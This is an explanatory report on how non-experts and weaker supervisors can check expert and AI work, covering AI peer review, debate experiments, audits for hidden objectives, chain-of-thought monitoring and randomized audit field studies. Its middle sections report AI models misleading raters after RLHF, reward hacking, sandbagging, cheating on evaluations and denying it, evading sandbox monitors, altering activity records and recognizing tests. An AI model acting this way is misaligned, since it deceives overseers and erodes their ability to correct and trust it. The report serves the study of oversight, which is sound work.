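People in an experiment may check more carefully than they would at work, because they suspect the researchers have hidden something. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round. One participant who had failed a task said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Participants did some checking of their own in about 92% of the silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but they recognized 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

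The effect of a warning may also wear off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect does fade this quickly, experiments in which a third or half of the items are defective will overstate how well people check at work, where a flawed report may follow months of good ones.

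Other features of these experiments lower the detection rates. Participants in the study by Ma and colleagues had half an hour for two unfamiliar documents and faced no consequences for mistakes. One programmer in the other experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. It is unclear whether these features outweigh the effect of the extra suspicion. Warnings and bonuses did not solve the problem for the marketing professionals, though, so motivation alone probably can't make up for a lack of knowledge.

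An organization could measure how well its own staff detect defects by occasionally planting some in ordinary work. This might also keep checkers expecting errors, but the effect would have to last for months, and these experiments can't show whether it would because they took place in single sessions.

### Lending a non-expert an AI reviewer

An overseer who can't find the flaws can ask an AI model to look for them. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review the papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times did not reveal additional errors, so the gain came from combining systems that miss different errors.

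All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (committing to an analysis before seeing the data) and about reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but none of the systems flagged their absence. Litvak compares this to AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document. AI reviewers caught many of the other omissions, so a non-expert is likely to be better off with one than without, although both can miss the same omissions.

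The best system also made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, at roughly 30 cents per paper. About seven comments per paper corresponded to planted errors. The others may have been valid criticisms, since the original papers had their own flaws, or they may have been wrong. Litvak did not measure false positives. A specialist could discard the bad comments, but a non-expert may have no basis for doing so. Researchers working on AI critics and debate are trying to solve this problem.

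In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and had AI reviewers examine both the altered papers and unaltered copies. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, AI judges combined with automatic checks found fewer than 10% of the comments on the unaltered papers clearly false.

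The leading systems did worse than their average on mathematics, where a non-expert most needs help. Of their comments about mathematics, 30% were false in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine-learning papers. An overseer who lacks the mathematics to tell which comments are false might delay a sound paper or, after a few false alarms, start ignoring valid comments.

Results also depended heavily on which model did the review and how the researchers instructed it. When a one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. A non-expert who receives a favorable AI review can't tell from the review whether the paper is sound or the reviewer missed its errors. Testing the reviewer on a few documents with known errors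 would help them judge, and would be sensible whenever an organization changes its model or instructions.

Misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. The planted examples included misquoted values and reversed conclusions. Unverified AI output contains similar errors when it cites real papers that don't support its claims. Skepthical, a reviewer that the researchers built to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, had the same instructions and access to the papers but never retrieved any. In machine learning, requiring retrieval gave no advantage, apparently because the models already knew much of the literature. In fields the models know less well, an overseer would benefit from checking that the AI reviewer has opened the sources.

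## Experiments with weak supervisors of stronger AI models

Like a non-expert who uses an AI reviewer, AI developers need to judge models that may know more than anyone available to check them. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for methods that let weak supervisors judge stronger AI models reliably. A weak supervisor is a person or AI model that is less capable at the task than the model it judges.

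### Imitating the expertise gap

Researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether a supervisor judged well, so they use tasks with known answers and supervisors who don't know them.

In one method, non-experts work with an AI model that knows more about the subject than they do but less than experts do. Once the non-experts settle on an answer, experts they weren't allowed to consult grade it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions and questions about long passages that they had little time to read. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI model did better than the model alone and better than people without its help.

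Other researchers withhold information from the judge, who has to answer a question about a story that only the AI models can read, though the models may quote from it. A small AI model can also judge a larger one, which makes it practical to collect tens of thousands of verdicts.

These methods simulate different kinds of ignorance. A judge who hasn't read the story will usually understand the decisive sentence once somebody quotes it, but a hospital board may not understand a quotation from a surgical journal. Success in experiments that hide a story from the judge is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help the board.

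### Consultancy and debate

Most of the experiments compare two procedures. In consultancy, a single model tries to convince the judge:

1. The researchers give the model a question with two possible answers and tell it which one to defend. Half the time, this is the wrong answer.
2. The model argues for its answer, and the judge may ask questions.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge chooses an answer.

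In debate, the judge hears both sides:

1. Two models, often copies of the same one, receive opposite answers to defend.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. The judge reads the exchange and chooses.

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate, hoping that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. Suppose a claimant states the total of 1,024 invoices, a challenger says it is wrong, and the judge has time to look at only one invoice. The claimant has to give a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the two add up to the total. The challenger then picks the half with the wrong subtotal, and the claimant splits that half in the same way. After ten splits only one invoice remains, and the judge checks it against the claimant's figure.

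If the total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong at every split, so a challenger who knows the invoices can always lead the judge to a false figure. If the total is right, an honest claimant gives only true figures, and the challenger has no error to find. The judge checks ten additions and one invoice. The challenger's knowledge determines where the judge looks, whereas an interactive proof by random checks relies on chance to find an error.

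Irving and colleagues also proved a result about judges who can do only quick checks, which take time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP by reading one side's argument, and problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class, with the help of two perfect debaters.

The challenger in the example has to know which half is wrong, and a real debater may not. An opponent who is sure that a long argument fails somewhere, but can't find the faulty step, can't direct the judge to it. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and newer versions of debate try to reduce it. The judge also has to get the final check right, so r (the probability that a checker recognizes a flaw) still matters, although the judge's question is much easier.

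### Early results

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiments on image classification, where the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately. But in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not improve judges' answers to hard reading questions. Results improved when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between AI models raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% without any help to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%.

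Part of this gain probably came from the quotations, since the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat consultancy, but when judges had the same information as the debaters, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

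Consultancy is also easy to outperform in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that judges do worse when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many human judges erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an honest adviser would not do. However, a consultant who has already delivered an unchecked report has a reason to defend it whether or not it is right, so this setup may be realistic for some overseers.

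### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made the comparison fairer. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its own solution, so it didn't have to defend an answer it considered wrong. In the debate condition, a critic (the same strong model with different instructions) read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decided whether the solution was correct.

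The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The table shows how much the critic added to this score and, based on a review of the transcripts, how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

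| Task | Strong model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge's own checking, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
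| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

In three pairings, the critic led judges to approve 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions, without rejecting many more correct ones. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles on its own, yet it benefited from the critic about as much as any other judge. A critic might point out that the proposed rule fails on one of the example grids, and checking this is much easier than finding the right rule. A large expertise gap therefore didn't stop the critic from helping, as long as the judge could check the objection.

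Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. Both conditions failed in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The drop in the gpt-oss judge's checking from 82% to 31% is still worrying, because an overseer who receives a critic's opinion may stop looking at the work and just summarize what the critic wrote.

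Where the critic helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability, so a non-expert with a poor critic is unlikely to reach good verdicts. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, and the judge reached the same verdict without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the code tasks, a second model that only defended the solution was no substitute for a critic. An organization that wants to try this could therefore start with one independent critique of each document.

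### Larger gaps and human judges

Even a useful critic may not be enough as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and measured the gap with Elo ratings. These come from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point in every 11 games. At that gap, the estimated success rate of oversight was about 52% in debate but only 9% to 14% in the other three games, which included finding a flaw deliberately inserted in computer code. Success fell in all four games as the gap grew. The figures depend on the rules of the games, but debate seems to delay the decline without preventing it.

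Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people. They judged scientific and technological topics that few of them knew, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

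Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate result is encouraging because the judges, like many real overseers, lacked expertise. But they chose between two options, so guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people in the debate group being right at the end, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The debate group also started lower, and the difference in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance.

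Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may also be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they were not very weak supervisors on this task.

Combining several human judges by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Panels of AI judges did not improve accuracy significantly, even with more members. When similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, but the opposite happened on diverse panels. This fits Goldman's point that agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the judges reached their views independently.

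Debate may also be hard for the weakest judges to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened stronger judges' results by about 3% to 4%. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed series of steps than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. However, if both models make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

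### When approval becomes the goal

In the experiments so far, nobody rewarded the models for persuading the judge, although developers often reward models this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If raters overlook certain errors, the model can learn to make them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's computer programs or its answers to questions about long passages. After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people's approval of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The detection rate fell although the checkers had not changed. A rate that an organization measured last year may therefore be too high for a new model,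 even if the new model makes no more errors than the old one.

Debate might counteract this, because a critic learns to expose errors while the other model learns to persuade. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The judge saw only the visible solution, not the true answer. In the ordinary condition, the solver earned more reward when the judge approved more often. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which earned the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

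Without the critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With the critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%), and a model whose reward depended on the true answers reached 77.3%. More importantly, accuracy with the critic did not collapse after its peak. In real use nobody has the true answers, so nobody would know when to stop training.

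The critic could also learn to fool the judge. When the researchers set no word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model. Critics under training can raise false alarms, which a weak judge may not be able to distinguish from true ones.

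### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

An auditor can also investigate the model that produces the answers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective it would not reveal. The model learned to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores AI answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers asked four teams, who knew nothing of this, to find out what was wrong with the model.

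Three teams, which had access to the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), found the hidden objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used software that translates parts of the model's internal activity into concepts a person can read. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

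One failure doesn't prove that conversation is never enough. The game was also easier than a real audit in some ways, because the teams had reason to expect a problem and the training data included documents that described the supposed flaws. Still, the difference in access is a plausible explanation for the result. A client who receives only a consultant's finished report is in a similar position to the fourth team. Drafts, prompts and logs could reveal a missing check or hidden AI use that the report doesn't.

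Full access doesn't guarantee success either. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, held an auditing game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of an AISI report, lists the institute's most difficult sandbagging models among the cases that are usually much harder to catch. In these cases the model seems unaware of its own problem, so auditors can't find the problem by questioning it.

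### Tasks that remain matters of judgment

An overseer's hardest decisions often lack answers that researchers can check, unlike mathematics problems and programming tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Its main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe enough to use. Developers can't simply release the system and see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to judge how well indirect tests predict its behavior.

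Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share an assumption that makes them fail together, the chance could be as high as 10%. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore understate the risk by a factor of up to 100, even if every test report is correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate has no good solution to this problem yet. No single figure shows how strongly the three tests' errors are related, so a judge can't settle the dispute by checking one, as the judge in the invoice example could.

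They also expect AI errors to be harder to notice than human ones. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss. AI models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Scientists often correct such errors eventually because later experiments fail, but a board or regulator may have to decide before then.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could break a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can check, such as whether an experiment has overlooked another possible cause. This is a reasonable hope, and a critic who points out one serious flaw can be useful even if nobody can weigh all the evidence. However, their experiments don't test whether debate does this. Bowkis and colleagues regard better oversight methods as one of the two leading approaches to the problem. The other is to train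 models on tasks people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't.

### Practice in the laboratories and comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories may still use them, since companies don't publish everything they do. Simpler related methods are already common. Developers routinely have one AI model review another's actions, which resembles the single critique in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. But without a documented deployment, nobody outside the companies can measure how many errors debate catches in production.

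Bodkin and colleagues think that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, code output grew while human review comments per line fell. This drop could mean that the code improved or that reviewers read it less carefully.

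Their proposal is to audit people's understanding of the work:

1. Independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting, without AI assistance, much as a student defends a thesis.
3. The auditors grade their understanding. Somebody in the team must thoroughly understand the design, what the implementation does and how the team produced it. The team also needs a good grasp of the findings. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model that the whole field doesn't understand.
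4. If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of work until it has corrected the problem. Repeated failures can cost the unit its permission to release products.

Such an audit could reveal that a consultant skipped a check even when the finished report is correct. Asking why the report relies on one study and not another might show that the consultant never opened either. Overseers also need to audit only a sample of the work, and people who know they may have to explain themselves have a reason to check.

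Nobody has measured how well comprehension audits work. Someone who checked a report carefully may still explain it badly, and a night's preparation may be enough to explain an unchecked report well. The overseer also needs auditors who understand the field, or confident wrong answers will pass. The audits are no use against leaks and little use against hidden AI use, since an author can understand a report written with AI.

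### Reading a model's reasoning

Overseers of AI agents have another source of evidence: the reasoning that many models write out before they act, known as a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and alert a person. This narrows the expertise gap considerably. It takes skill to recognize that a complicated program only appears to pass its tests, but almost anybody can understand a sentence describing a plan to fake the result.

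Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to cheat on computer security tasks, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI often detects cheating by combining manual review with an AI monitor that looks at both reasoning and actions. To estimate how much the monitor misses, the researchers tried it on cheating they had already found by hand, much as an organization can test its checkers with seeded defects. In one case, an ordinary security alert revealed that a model working on a misconfigured, impossible task had tried to reach AISI's testing systems from an outside service.

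In May 2026, AISI published a broader assessment based on interviews with 25 experts. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four sources of evidence: a model's internal activity, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The institute found that current methods mostly work well but rely on properties that future models may not have. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate.

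Written reasoning is the most informative source, according to Taylor. However, new designs might let models do all their reasoning internally, and the experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Tests before release lose value if models recognize them and behave differently. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could become a fallback. Developers have begun to use the simplest ones, but these methods as a whole are not yet mature enough to replace written reasoning.

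*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that by December many of the properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing can leave less text for a monitor to read.

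AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without the model's usual safeguards, succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

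In 96% of runs in one pre-release evaluation, the same model considered whether it was being tested. Good behavior in such a test is weaker evidence of good behavior at work, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. The researchers call both imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more capable.

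Reading models' written reasoning still works in some serious cases. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their written reasoning remained transparent. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI expects monitoring to remain useful where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties that monitoring relies on, so they could lose some of their ability to detect misconduct without noticing.

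## Field experiments on audits

Tests with seeded defects measure how often a checker recognizes a flaw, but not whether people behave better when they expect a check. A count of detected violations doesn't measure this either. If an audit office finds 50 violations one year and 20 the next, its auditors may have become worse at finding them, or more people may have followed the rules because they expected an audit.

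Random assignment can show whether an audit changes conduct. Researchers draw lots to decide who faces an audit, then measure the conduct of both groups in the same way, without relying on the auditors' findings. Because only chance decides who is audited, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the audit. The measurement is the hard part, because the researchers need a better way to find violations than the audit they are testing.

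### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads of sand, rocks and gravel with government grants, typically about $8,800 each. In each village, an elected committee bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money at public meetings. A village normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the government's audit agency. In 283 randomly chosen villages, people were told before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present their findings at a village meeting.

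Olken measured theft by comparing each committee's accounts with an independent estimate of what the road had cost:

1. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimeters square, at random points in the road. They measured the materials in each hole and used the road's length and width to estimate the total quantities.
2. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from sources outside the village and used the median.
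3. They asked workers which tasks had been paid work, for how many hours and at what wage.
4. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so the team built four short test roads with known quantities of material. These showed how much would seem to be missing even if nobody stole anything.

In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is compatible with a true effect of zero to about 17 points, and one version of the analysis estimated the difference at only 4.8 points. The evidence is stronger when the figures include smaller structures such as culverts and retaining walls, with an estimate of about nine points in every version.

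The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Villages that had already had an audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first. Theft therefore seems to have fallen because villages expected an audit, rather than because auditors corrected anything.

The auditors rarely, if ever, found enough evidence to prosecute anyone. They reported some problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. For example, half the villages had kept the daily ledger incorrectly, and 38% had broken the rules for choosing suppliers. But villages whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 points less missing spending, while the auditors' scores for the physical road did not predict missing money. An overseer who can't judge a road may therefore still learn something from its paperwork, at least until officials learn to falsify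 it more convincingly.

Nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain, probably because officials had little reason to fear punishment. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, the estimated missing share was about 6%. Lagunes (2017) makes the same point about monitoring in general, and cites a study of Buenos Aires in which government crackdowns reduced padded prices and kickbacks in procurement by up to 18%.

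Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, a benefit the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, a large difference given that only 30% of all households had such work. Olken could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they worked better. Still, an overseer who measured only the missing money would have overlooked this change.

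The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468. They would probably be worth paying for even if they never led to a conviction.

### What villagers could and couldn't judge

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who receives one. In randomly chosen villages, the researchers distributed 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting at which the committee had to account for its spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, which accounted for far more of the money, did not fall.

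In *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, Olken (2009) asked 3,691 villagers how likely corruption was in their road project. Villagers were more suspicious where the committee had reported inflated prices, but hardly more suspicious where it had reported inflated quantities. Many people know what a load of sand costs, but even an engineer has to dig to find out how much of it is in a road. Officials seem to have understood this, since the prices they reported were on average no higher than market prices, and all the missing money was in the quantities.

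The villagers' suspicions were also unrelated to missing wages, so better information probably doesn't explain why wage theft fell. Olken suggests that workers had more to gain from exposing it. A common trick was to ask villagers to work for free and then bill the project for their wages. A worker who exposed this could claim the money, whereas the benefit of exposing thin gravel would be spread over the whole village. The meetings reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and couldn't attend. This fits the explanation, although Olken calls the evidence speculative.

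People close to the work need both the ability to notice a violation and a reason to act on it. In a consultant's report, a made-up reference is easier to notice than a real one that doesn't support the text, just as an inflated price is easier to notice than missing gravel.

Some villages also received anonymous comment forms, which seem to have reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them. Neighborhood heads who distributed the forms apparently gave them to supporters of the project, so the comments were more favorable and missing spending did not fall. An organization that asks managers to choose which of their staff answer a survey about misconduct could have the same problem.

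Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a later paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, drew on the same experiment and reached a more hopeful conclusion about participation. They found that the invitations and forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without a guaranteed audit, but had no effect where an audit was due. People may stop watching when they believe a professional will do it for them. Because the paper covers the same villages, it isn't an independent replication, but its findings are a reason not to assume that the benefits of audits and of watchful colleagues add up.

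### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the villagers, who lacked the means to measure a road, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the instruments and training they needed, yet many still reported false results. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test whether different incentives would reduce false reporting.

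Under the ordinary system, a factory with high pollution potential chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably skipped measurements and made up the numbers. Inventing readings is much like passing on unverified AI output, since the client pays for a check that nobody carried out.

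The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
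4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants still under the ordinary system. Auditors there had no warning and faced no consequences.

| Result | Ordinary system | Changed system |
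|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported at most about 12% of these violations. They could easily have found the violations by taking the measurements, so replacing them with better-qualified people on the same terms would probably have achieved little. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

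About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the changed system. The reduction came from the worst polluters, which also faced the harshest penalties from the regulator. The fraction of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the analysis caps the most extreme readings. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

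The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize when they began. The experiment also lasted only two years. Plants might eventually learn to bribe their assigned auditors, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors could begin to collude with the people who back-check them.

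An overseer who knows no chemistry could still run this system. Assigning auditors at random and comparing two readings of the same chimney takes no expertise, although someone has to be able to take the second reading.

### Tax records in Denmark

Tax authorities often don't need a second expert because someone else has already recorded the correct figure. In Denmark, employers and other third parties report much of people's income directly to the tax authority. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied how much difference this reporting makes, using a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

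The audits revealed almost no tax evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither affected third-party-reported income, presumably because there was little evasion to deter. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the study, attributes low tax evasion in advanced economies more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

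The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but it did not randomize which income had a third-party record. People who earn self-reported income may differ from employees in other ways, so the records may not explain the whole gap in underreporting. The true gap could also be larger than the audits suggest, since auditors can easily miss cash income that nobody wrote down.

An independent record can replace expertise because the overseer only has to compare it with what the taxpayer reported. A clerk who knows nothing about dentistry can't tell whether the income on a dentist's tax return is plausible, but can see that it is lower than the salary the clinic reported. Software can make the same comparison for millions of returns. But the record has to come from someone with no reason to help the taxpayer cheat. If the clinic and the dentist agree on a cash payment, both can leave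 it out of their reports.

### Equivalents for AI-related violations

The three methods carry over unevenly to violations that involve AI.

| Method | AI output passed on unverified | Hidden use of AI | Leak of confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's measurement | A specialist checks a random sample of claims and calculations | No reliable equivalent in the finished work | No equivalent in the finished work |
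| Back-check | A second reviewer repeats some of the first reviewer's checks | A second investigator reviews the same drafts and account records | A second analyst reviews data transfers that the first one cleared |
| Third-party record | Library catalogues and court databases, for references | The AI provider's account records | Network logs and the provider's records |

Unverified output is the easiest of the three to measure. A specialist can trace a random sample of a report's claims to their sources, as the engineers dug at random points in the road. Documents that their writers are known to have checked carefully could serve as the test roads did, by showing how many mistakes remain after careful checking. But a skipped check may leave no errors, so the measurement gives consultants a reason to avoid errors, not to check work they expect to be correct. That may be enough for a client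 who cares only about accuracy.

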